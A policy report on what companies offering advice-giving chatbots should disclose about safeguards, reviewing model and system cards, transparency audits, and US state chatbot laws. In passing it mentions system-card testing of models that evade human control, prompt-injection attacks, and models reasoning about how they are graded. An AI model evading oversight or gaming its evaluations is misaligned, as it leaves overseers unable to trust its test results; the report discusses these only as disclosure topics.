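# What Deployers of Advice-Giving AI Should Have to Disclose About Safeguards

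## Advice-giving AI, its safeguards and the documents that describe them

Advice-giving AI is any chatbot or assistant that people ask for advice about their health, money, legal position or personal life, whether or not the company sells it for that purpose. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples, as is a symptom checker on a hospital's website. Companies that offer these products add safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent or limit harm from the answers, and publish documents about them, often in a form they choose. The policy question is what companies should have to publish so that users and outside researchers can tell in advance where a product will fail.

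Many people would be among those users. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health reason, and 25% use them to work out what is causing their symptoms. The best recent figures on personal finance are British. In April 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, commissioned a survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts. Its *AI Consumer Research* found that 16% of them used AI for some personal finance task, and that 61% of those users, or roughly one in ten bank customers, asked it to suggest what they should do. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that about one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support.

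The line between information and advice isn't obvious. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted only conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do ("Should I…?") and left out requests for facts. By that measure, about 6% of Claude conversations were requests for guidance, most often about health and careers. But someone who asks what a lab result means, and then decides alone whether to see a doctor, isn't counted, though a wrong answer could hurt that person just as badly. Kikuchi and colleagues report that a fifth of American adults use chatbots to understand lab results. A definition of advice-giving AI based on the product and its uses, rather than the wording of the question, would include this use.

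The words "whether or not the company sells it for that purpose" also matter, because a disclosure rule that covered only products sold as advisers would miss ChatGPT. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots unregulated, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. In the research it describes, 44% of investors and would-be investors aged 18 to 40 wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated.

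### Developers and deployers

The developer is the company that trains a model, and the deployer is the company that offers the public a product built on it. OpenAI is both when it offers ChatGPT. A bank that rents a model from OpenAI and puts its own name on the chat window is only a deployer. It sends its customers' messages to OpenAI's servers and gets answers back, but never holds a copy of the model.

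Such a deployer writes the standing instructions that the model receives at the start of each conversation, chooses any filters of its own, and can read the logs if it keeps them. It can also test the model by asking it questions. But it can't see how the developer trained the refusals, or which failures the developer found in internal tests and left out of its published documents. It may not know exactly when the developer changed something.

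*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a hospital trial in China that covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits and gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The researchers had the conversation logs, which give about as good a view of a chatbot's advice as a deployer gets. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients' treatment shifted in the same direction, as access to the chatbot cut the chance of leaving with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%, and raised the chance of a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from a baseline of 23%.

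Logs can't establish why the chatbot leaned this way. Chen and colleagues reasonably infer from OpenAI's published guidelines and Anthropic's statements about Claude that the cause is guardrails, which developers train into their models partly to limit legal liability. A hospital in this position can measure how a safeguard affects its own patients after they have acted on the advice, but it has to guess what the developer built. The same researchers cite audits in which disclaimers and referral advice differed between developers, so a deployer that switches suppliers may change its safeguards without deciding to.

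### The main safeguards and how they fail

Trained refusals are built into the model, which the developer trains to decline certain requests, such as those for self-harm instructions, or to give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. This training can become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI has since reported that giving GPT-5.5 Instant summaries of earlier warning signs improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The company still describes risk that emerges slowly over a conversation as a difficult, long-term problem.

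A filter is a separate program that scores messages or answers for danger and blocks those that score above a threshold. It fails when the score is too low, which is the reason OpenAI gave for content that should have been blocked and wasn't. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous content but also more harmless conversations, so describing a filter requires two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing a safeguard in which the safeguard acts, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it acts. Either number is close to meaningless alone, since a filter that blocked everything would have perfect sensitivity. The same two numbers apply to any safeguard that has to recognise a danger before it acts.

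Crisis referral is one such safeguard. When a user seems suicidal, the product shows a hotline, such as 988 in the US or Samaritans in the UK. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York examined ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions, with a vignette test, which checks safety using invented cases written by experts instead of real conversations. According to heise online's *ChatGPT Health*, a banner linking to crisis lines appeared reliably when a fictional patient spoke vaguely of suicidal thoughts. It usually did not appear when the patient described a concrete plan, such as taking certain pills, and also supplied normal lab results. Few people would have guessed that the banner would fail there, since normal lab results have no bearing on whether someone will take the pills. Medical Brief reported OpenAI's reply that the study did not reflect how people typically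 use the product, an objection that any vignette test has to answer.

Age checks sort users so that minors get stricter protections. The deployer may ask for a date of birth, inspect an identity document or estimate age from behaviour, and anyone it sorts wrongly gets the wrong level of protection. In its 2025 post, OpenAI described extra protections for users it knows to be under 18. These do little for a teenager whose age it doesn't know, though OpenAI also applied stronger blocking to people who were not logged in. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes parental controls, which let a parent link accounts and adjust settings but help only families that set them up.

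A warning is a line telling the user that the answer may be wrong or is no substitute for a professional. The simplest failure is to have no warning at all. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma et al., 2025) looked for medical disclaimers in the output of models released from 2022 onwards. The share of answers to medical questions that carried one fell from over 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI companies stop issuing medical disclaimers* (2025). Warnings can also fail by appearing on nearly everything, like the cautions about antibiotics in the Chinese hospital, because they then give a patient little help in telling a risky drug from a safe one.

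A referral goes further than a warning by telling the user to see a professional, such as a doctor, a lawyer or a debt adviser. The model can misjudge how urgent the referral is. In the Mount Sinai test, NDTV reported, ChatGPT Health recommended too low a level of care in 52% of the emergencies. Even a correct referral can be useless if the user can't follow it. Anthropic's researchers found people telling Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

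The last safeguard is human review. When automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context and decide whether to dismiss it, ban the account or, if someone other than the user is in imminent danger, call the police. OpenAI says it uses reviewers partly because automated systems can detect a signal without identifying the intent behind it. But reviewers assess what the system has flagged, so they may never see a harmful conversation that it misses. Even when they do see one, the harm may already have happened.

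Different companies provide these safeguards, which matters for deciding who should disclose what. Refusals come with the model, as do hotline numbers in the text of an answer, because OpenAI builds that referral into the model's behaviour. Crisis banners, age checks and teams of reviewers are part of the product, so a deployer that pays to use another company's model has to supply its own or operate without them.

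### The documents

The model card is the oldest of the AI documents. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- or two-page record, released with a model, that describes its intended uses, unsuitable uses, test results and limits. They wanted the results broken down by group, such as age or skin type, because an average can hide a model that works badly for some people. The developer writes the card, and the proposal does not assign anyone else to check it. The intended readers include engineers, policymakers and people affected by the model.

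A system card is a longer report on a released AI system, including its safety tests and safeguards. The developer writes this one too, sometimes with results from outside testers, and no regulator has to approve the text as it would a medicine's label. The readers are mostly researchers, journalists and business customers. A developer can document a model without documenting the system people use. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, pointed out in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) that Google had published a model card for PaLM 2 but, at the time, no such document for Bard, the chatbot people were using, which ran on PaLM 2.

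Medicine has had longer to work on the problem, and three of its documents are natural comparisons.

A drug label is the regulated text that accompanies a medicine and states its uses, doses, risks and evidence. The manufacturer drafts it and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the wording. Doctors and pharmacists are the main readers, although some medicines also come with a guide for patients. The most serious risks go in a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent safety warning.

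A trial registry is a public database where the people running a clinical trial register it before it starts and post its results after it ends. Staff at ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, check entries for obvious errors and gaps but do not vouch for the science. Researchers and journal editors read the entries, partly to catch outcome switching, which means reporting a different measure of success from the one announced before the study. Other fields have copied the idea. Chen and colleagues, for example, entered their hospital experiment in a registry that economists use.

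A device summary is a public document that sums up the evidence used to authorise a medical device. The manufacturer usually drafts it. For the riskiest devices, the FDA reviews and publishes the summary in the US, and an independent certifying body validates it in the European Union. The usual readers are doctors, hospital buyers and researchers.

All three describe a product largely from tests. Once the product is in use, regulators also collect adverse event reports, which describe harm the product may have caused but do not establish the cause. NTIA mentioned the FDA's database of such reports as a precedent for giving people access to disclosures about AI.

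### What makes a disclosure useful

A disclosure about a safeguard is useful if people who have read it can predict or avoid the safeguard's failures better than people who have not. A researcher could test this by giving the disclosure to half of a group, showing everyone the same twenty conversations, and asking in which ones the safeguard will fail. If the people who read the disclosure do no better than the others, it is not useful, however long or candid it is.

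Two passages in OpenAI's 2025 post differ greatly in how well they help readers predict when safeguards will fail. One admits that safeguards weaken in long conversations. I think we can tell without an experiment that this admission helps, because a reader would expect failure at the two-hundredth message rather than the second, and a parent or researcher would know to check long conversations.

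The post also states that GPT-5 cut undesirable responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with the earlier GPT-4o. That figure alone doesn't show how often GPT-5 still gives such responses, because a fall from 40% to 30% and a fall from 4% to 3% are both cuts of 25%.

A disclosure may also help readers predict a failure without helping them avoid it. The people who told Claude they could not afford a professional might read and believe that a chatbot is no replacement for a doctor, and still have nowhere else to go. A researcher may be able to make a good prediction from the same sentence. Comparing readers with non-readers also leaves out one benefit of disclosure. A company that knows it must publish an embarrassing number may fix the problem first, which protects people who never open the document.

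Disclosure can also serve a separate purpose, accountability after harm. A dated record of what a company tested, knew and promised can help an injured person, a court or a regulator establish who was at fault, even if nobody read it beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the model card to serve both purposes, by helping people understand a model's likely failures before deploying it and by helping those it affected pursue remedies. A document can serve one purpose well and the other badly. For example, a thousand pages of test logs might provide the evidence to win a lawsuit but be useless as a warning.

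Accountability also requires somewhere for users to take complaints. In the FCA survey, only 40% of consumers knew that they would have no formal route to redress if they acted on investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot and it went wrong. Among those already using AI for their finances, 41% thought they had at least one protection that does not exist.

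## What model cards and system cards say about safeguards

### From the model card to the system card

Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card for models that did one job. Their two worked examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and another that detects toxic comments. They worried that people learned of systematic errors only once a product was in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Releasing a card with the model was supposed to reveal such errors earlier.

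The proposed card has nine sections. The first two identify the model and its version, describe its intended users and uses, and name the uses that are out of scope, an idea the researchers took from warning labels on food and toys. The next two list the factors that may change performance, such as a person's age or the camera equipment, and the metrics, including the threshold for classifying a face as smiling. Three more cover the evaluation data, the training data if the developer can describe them, and the results for single groups and for combinations such as sex and skin type. The last two cover ethical considerations and caveats.

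The model card format would suit a crisis filter quite well, because a filter, like a smile detector, performs one task, has a threshold and may work badly for some groups of people. It suits a chatbot much less. People ask ChatGPT about anything, so its unsuitable uses can't be listed in a line or two, as a smile detector's can. None of the format's nine sections is for safeguards, because a smile detector doesn't need measures such as a hotline banner or a team of reviewers.

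OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in 2023, and other leading developers adopted the format. Tests of how a model treats people in distress came later. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said in the system card that it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. The first results came that October, almost three years after ChatGPT's public release, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers mental health and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot.

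Even these tests left out many ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most evaluations in this area have focused on emergencies. A woman asking how to support her depressed brother isn't in an emergency, but bad advice could hurt them both. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped build the new benchmark, which OpenAI released in September. Two weeks later, the card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included a section on it.

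However, most of the growth in system cards has been about other dangers. A current card can run to tens of thousands of words, much of it on cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that evade human control. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews the cards as they come out, goes through the seven safety points that open OpenAI's November card. As he lists them, none is about health, legal or financial advice.

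### What the audits found

The broadest audit, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores companies rather than single documents. It uses 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a developer could make public. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered the information themselves, using AI agents to search and checking the agents' findings by hand.

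The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the researchers rewrote the indicators between editions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The added indicators cover how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use, so a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points.

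The 2024 score was also somewhat inflated. In 2023 the researchers used only information that was already public, and the average was 37. In 2024 they let companies publish new information in reports written for the index, which earned points on an average of 16.6 indicators. So changes in method account for a good deal of the apparent rise and fall. Comparing only the companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 removes the effect of the newcomers, but not of the new questions. Among these companies, OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29, Anthropic 5 and Google 6. Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

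For someone drafting a rule on safeguards, the low level of disclosure matters more than the trend. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish tests of their models' risks, but often describe the methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. Only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and a model trained on the test questions may do better on them than on new ones.

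Use and impact after release were among the most opaque topics. A regulator could rarely learn from a developer how often people ask its chatbot about debt, or what happens to them afterwards. Anthropic did publish a count of guidance conversations, but the count didn't measure how people fared.

Companies that sell mainly to businesses also scored higher. The top three all do, including IBM, which scored 95. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are in a middle group that averages 36. One plausible reason is that corporate buyers can refuse to sign a contract until they see the documentation, while individuals seeking advice don't have that leverage. If so, the companies whose products most people use for advice face the least pressure to document them.

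Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A small company could build a health chatbot on one without speaking to the developer, and the model card might be the only safety document it has. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, as of January 11, 2026. They searched the cards for safety terms based on a US government list of risks, and recorded whether each model came with a licence and an acceptable use policy.

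Of the models, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had a use policy. The figure for safety fields comes from a keyword search, which cannot distinguish a card that reports a careful test from one that only warns the model "may generate harmful content". According to Chae and colleagues, developers often offer a general disclaimer without describing how they tested the model, which failures they observed or what conditions weaken the safeguards. This is their judgement of the cards, not a count. They say such disclaimers do not help anyone assess realistic situations, notably role-play and conversations that escalate over many messages.

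Developers often train one model on the output of another, and the new model can pick up the older one's tendency to refuse certain questions. Few model or system cards disclose this in any standard way. A deployer who sees a model decline a question about overdoses therefore can't tell whether the developer trained it to refuse or it inherited the refusal from a model that nobody has tested for this purpose.

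How much a card contained depended on who made the model and had almost nothing to do with the model's popularity. Differences in downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in governance terms. Detailed cards may still increase downloads. Weixin Liang and colleagues, who analysed about 32,000 cards in 2024, added detailed cards to 42 models, and downloads rose by 29%. Their experiment changed only the cards, whereas across hundreds of models, differences in ability and in the maker's reputation probably outweigh any effect of the cards.

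The experiment is good evidence that cards affect which model people choose, but not that they help anyone foresee a failure. People download a model before they have used it, and nobody asked the downloaders which requests it would mishandle. A detailed card might attract them by making the model easier to install or its maker look more careful, even if its section on limits were wrong. A card that clearly described a serious weakness might rightly discourage downloads, which would have counted as a failure in this experiment.

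### Two current system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out within three weeks of each other in September. Both companies have since released newer models. The entries below for Astra come from the card's chapters on safety and health, and those for Opus 5.5 come from the executive summary, which is all that many deployers will read. "Not stated" means that the written description of the test, or the summary, does not give the item.

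| Model and topic | Test | Number of cases | Result | Length of conversations | Known failures | Product or model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: health | HealthBench | 5,000 | 58.3 out of 100 (GPT-5.6 Sol: 57.0) | One graded answer per case | No examples | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra: health questions from clinicians | HealthBench Professional | 525 | 64.7 out of 100 (GPT-5.6 Sol: 60.5) | Not stated | No examples | Not stated |
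| GPT-6 Astra: self-harm | Simulated users who react to the model's answers | Not stated | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol | "Extended", with no number of messages | No examples | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra: self-harm and violence | Conversations in which the danger emerges gradually | Not stated | Better than earlier models | Several messages, with no number | No examples | Model, then model with one added safeguard |
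| GPT-6 Astra: legal and financial advice | No dedicated test | – | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5: health | None in the summary | – | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5: mental health | Tests of user wellbeing | Not stated | Comparable to Claude Opus 5 | Not stated | No examples | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5.5: legal and financial advice | None in the summary | – | – | – | – | – |

HealthBench is the fullest entry, but even its score is hard to use. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped OpenAI write the 5,000 scenarios and that an OpenAI model marks the answers against the doctors' criteria. The number of cases in the professional version comes from Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues' (2026) listing of the benchmark. In both versions, the tested model earns points for meeting criteria, so a score of 58.3 doesn't mean that 58.3% of the answers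 were safe. An answer can lose points for omitting a useful detail or for missing a heart attack, and a deployer can't tell from the score which happened.

OpenAI also adjusts the scores for length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On the professional version, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. The adjustment is sensible, and OpenAI explains it well enough for a reader to redo the calculation. OpenAI also acknowledges that the original HealthBench is nearing the point where noise hides real differences between the best models. On September 22, nearly three weeks after release, it replaced Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the tests.

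The self-harm results have a different limitation. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Hard cases are useful because a test that every model passes can't show whether a new one is better. But the results then support only a comparison between models. Like OpenAI's 25% figure for GPT-5, they don't show how often the model still fails.

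For the simulated conversations, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its safety policies. If that share were 99% and failures were independent, a conversation with 50 answers would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one that broke the policy (1 − 0.99^50). Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the true figure could be much lower. For a user in crisis, who has one conversation, the share of conversations with a failure would be a better measure of risk than the share of messages.

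Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, complained that in an earlier card OpenAI measured only whether the model had violated its policies on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A reply could comply with those policies and still be unhelpful, for instance by misjudging how urgent the situation was. MentalHealthBench partly answers this complaint, because OpenAI designed it to measure whether responses are helpful as well as safe.

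Anthropic reported self-harm tests more usefully for its late-2025 models by separating requests that involved clear risk, such as someone in crisis asking about methods, from harmless ones, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the risky requests and refused 0.075% of the harmless ones. These figures are close to the sensitivity and false alarm rate that a reader needs. The refusal rate also implies that the test included more than 1,300 answers to harmless requests, because a single refusal among fewer answers would give a higher rate. The weakness is that Anthropic wrote the requests itself. If real requests resembled them, 14 in every 1,000 people asking a clearly dangerous question would get an inappropriate answer.

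The last column of the table matters most to a deployer that rents its model. OpenAI runs its tests on challenging prompts without the product's other safeguards, to make sure that the model behaves well without them. A bank can learn from those results roughly what it is renting. For users under 18, OpenAI tests with the teenage protections switched on, and those results are closer to what a parent wants to know about ChatGPT. Both choices are defensible, but neither would have revealed the failure that the Mount Sinai researchers found in ChatGPT Health, where normal lab results made the crisis banner disappear, because a test of the model's replies does not check the banner.

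Anthropic's cards contain a more worrying example. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some respects at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. It added that it had largely fixed the problem on claude.ai, its own chat product, by updating the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions). A company that built a counselling app on the same model would not have got that fix unless it wrote similar instructions itself. In September, Anthropic again found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the next model's handling of harmful requests.

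A deployer who read the June card closely would have known to test its own product for this failure. The passage is one of the more useful disclosures about a safeguard in any recent card because Anthropic named the failure, the kind of conversation in which it occurs and the layer of the product that corrects it. Most entries in the table name none of these.

Safety tests may also use different settings from the product. Many models can spend more or less effort reasoning before they answer. For an update to GPT-5.6 in August 2026, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest setting because that is how most people use the models. This choice is easy to disclose, and without the disclosure a reader might assume that the tests used the highest setting.

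Results for legal and financial advice are also missing, and the FCA's survey findings rule out lack of demand as the explanation, at least for financial advice. Astra's card includes a test of factual errors, using conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong, and some of those may well have been about tax or tenancy. OpenAI's description does not break the results down by subject, so a debt charity choosing a model would learn that Astra makes fewer mistakes than Sol but not whether it makes fewer mistakes about debt. Determining whether any of these tests predict failures in real use is a separate and harder problem.

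### Why companies publish less

Companies rarely explain why a particular result is missing. In its best-known explanation for withholding information, OpenAI cited competition and safety in 2023 as reasons not to disclose GPT-4's size, training compute and training data. Mitchell and colleagues had already written that the section on a model's details should not force companies to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques.

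Competition and safety are respectable reasons for keeping a training method secret. They are much weaker reasons for leaving out how many conversations a self-harm test contained, since a competitor gains almost nothing from that number. Safety is a stronger objection when the information would help someone get around a safeguard, such as the exact wording that gets past a filter for weapons instructions. It applies less to a crisis banner, because suicidal people seldom try to get around one.

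Another reason appears in the Astra card. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in text the model reads, because recent models score so highly that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Companies retire health and self-harm tests on the same grounds. An old test can still show when a model gets worse, though a card full of scores near 100% would be tedious to read. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's score on one prompt-injection test fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 to 96.3% for GPT-5.5, which means failures rose from 2 to 37 per 1,000. Keeping an old test in an appendix would take a company little effort, and it would be especially useful because OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across cards.

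OpenAI also cited confusion when, six days after publishing the Astra card, it removed a chart comparing how often models reason about how they are being graded. It added examples of that reasoning instead. This seems a fair trade, because readers can learn more from a few real transcripts than from a chart whose measure few people understand. The same would be true of transcripts of failed conversations about self-harm, with the identifying and dangerous details removed.

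Wan and colleagues suspect that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of their index because large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. IBM's score of 95 suggests that thorough disclosure is possible, although IBM doesn't run a chatbot used by a billion people and so has less to fear from being frank about how one fails. The researchers don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on several of the most opaque topics, and they suggest that governments consider intervening.

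## What the law now makes deployers disclose

In the United States, most government intervention so far has come from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. By September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which can act as a friend or partner. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force and that the other nine take effect in 2027.

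Harm to teenagers prompted much of this legislation. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, many involving children. Lawmakers therefore focused mostly on suicide, sexual content and emotional dependence, and much less on wrong advice about medicines or debts.

Eichen explains in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* that the laws regulate whoever offers the chatbot to the public, whichever model it runs on. The statutes call this party the operator, and this report calls it the deployer. A charity that builds a counselling app on a rented model may therefore have duties of its own.

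### What deployers must tell users

All twelve laws require a notice that the user is talking to an AI system, but differ on when. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which several other states used as a model, requires it if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, or if the company knows the user is a minor. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a notice at the start of each day's first conversation. After that, the deployer could repeat it every three hours or keep it on screen, in type at least as large as any other text there.

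The notice makes sense on a companion app, where a lonely user may half believe the character is real. But it does little for someone asking ChatGPT about chest pain, who already knows they are talking to a machine and needs to know how often it misses a heart attack.

Several of the laws also forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. Tobey and colleagues found similar bans in at least eight separate state laws on mental health chatbots, including one in Tennessee that took effect in July 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Colorado's law extends the ban to other health professionals, dietitians and lawyers. Under the draft rules, the state would consider whether the company had controls to stop people creating chatbots with names like "therapist" or "lawyer", and whether its advertising implied a professional service.

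Colorado's ban on false credentials does not list financial advisers, so a debt chatbot that called itself a qualified adviser would not break it, though it might break the general law on deceptive advertising. The ban also does not require deployers to disclose anything about the quality of the advice, even though a chatbot that never claims to be a doctor can tell someone with appendicitis to stay at home.

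### California's count of crisis referrals

All twelve laws require deployers to have a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help, and some require deployers to publish it. SB 243 requires a company to put "details on the protocol" on its website but does not specify which details. A company could comply by writing that it shows a hotline banner when a user expresses suicidal intent. That would have fairly described how ChatGPT Health was meant to work, but it would not have told readers that normal lab results would make the banner disappear.

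From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report must include the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and the company's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with users.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If a company reports 100,000 referrals, it may have many users in crisis, an oversensitive filter or a popular product. A company that improves its detection will report more referrals and may look worse than a competitor that misses most cases. The law does not let a company put its total number of conversations in the report, because the report may include "only the information listed". The law also requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal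 thoughts, but the results are not on the list.

An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second number would have counted failures, but only those the company noticed. That version also required regular independent audits. By September 4, 2025, amendments had replaced the audits with self-reporting, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), and the count of referrals had replaced both numbers. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support, partly because it thought the weakened bill would give parents a false sense of protection.

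SB 243 is stronger on accountability. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A family could cite a company's failure to maintain or publish a protocol in such a lawsuit, even if the protocol would not have warned them.

### Adam's Law

California's second statute, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, requires much better evidence from companies. Governor Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. They apply mainly to companies that let children use their companion chatbots. A company that keeps children out must check ages and publicly describe how it does so.

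A company that allows children to use its chatbots must write a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially changed one. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the assessment must describe the methods and summarise the results of any tests for each type of harm the law covers. A company that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why it ran no tests of its own. The harms include foreseeable physical and financial harm, so the assessment should cover dangerous advice to a child about pills or money. The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the FDA regulates the chatbot as a medical device.

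The company must publish a child safety policy with a "high-level description" of how the chatbot prevents and responds to harm, but it does not have to publish the assessment. A parent might read that the product detects signs of self-harm but not see the company's figure for how often it does so.

Companies must commission a first outside audit by January 2029, or before launch if that is later, and another every two years. The auditor's report must document the tests of how well the protections work. The company then sends a summary to the state's Attorney General and posts a less detailed one on its website. The Attorney General can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. The public summary must describe the results of the auditor's assessment, but that could be a failure rate or just a sentence saying that the controls were adequate. A regulator that wanted the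 failure rate would have to ask for it explicitly.

Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032, so many small counselling apps will go years without one. Who can enforce the law also depends on the violation. A child who suffers harm can sue over a missing crisis protocol, but only public prosecutors can act on a misleading safety policy or a poor risk assessment. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

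By January 2028, companies must test with children and parents whether people can find and use the safety features. This smaller provision is worth copying. The law doesn't require a similar test of the child safety policy, although checking whether parents understand it would be about as easy.

### Colorado's draft rules and New York's restrictions

Colorado has come closer to asking how well a safeguard works. Its chatbot law, which Governor Polis signed in May 2026, requires an annual report to the Attorney General. The law also lets the Attorney General's office demand further measures of safeguards' "efficacy and reliability", according to a clause quoted in the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office published draft rules in August, accepted comments until October 26 and set them to take effect on January 1, 2027.

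Colorado's August draft fixes one of the problems with California's count. Companies would have to report the total number of conversations alongside the number of crisis referrals, and say which of five size bands they belong to. A company could reuse a report it wrote for another state if it added an appendix with anything else Colorado required.

Under the draft, a company would also report referral accuracy, the share of its referrals that were right. If it made 100,000 referrals and 80,000 were right, its accuracy would be 80% whether 100,000 conversations needed a referral or 400,000 did. But the safeguard would have caught 80% of those conversations in the first case and only 20% in the second. Accuracy leaves out everyone who needed a referral and didn't get one. To estimate sensitivity, the share of conversations needing a referral that got one, the company would have to examine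 a sample of conversations that received no referral.

The draft also says that methods for measuring suicidal thoughts should be scientifically tested for sensitivity and specificity, the share of harmless cases that a method correctly leaves alone. Its examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and a question from a standard depression questionnaire. These are good tools, but researchers validated them on people answering set questions, so a filter that infers danger from a rambling conversation about an ex-husband needs its own validation.

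New York took a different approach in S9051B, which Governor Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. According to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), the law restricts twelve kinds of chatbot features for users under 18, including simulated emotions, flattery and some uses of personal information from earlier conversations. Brinsa likes the law's focus on what a chatbot does, because a policy against flattering children reveals little about what the chatbot told a particular child.

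That criticism of published policies is fair, but restrictions on behaviour can also cause harm. Brinsa repeats the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a candy bar. The law may bar the chatbot from using its knowledge of the allergy to warn the child. A duty to publish failure rates would at least not prevent a useful answer.

### Duties on developers of the largest models

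Another set of laws covers the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. With each new model, developers must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and applies from January 2027.

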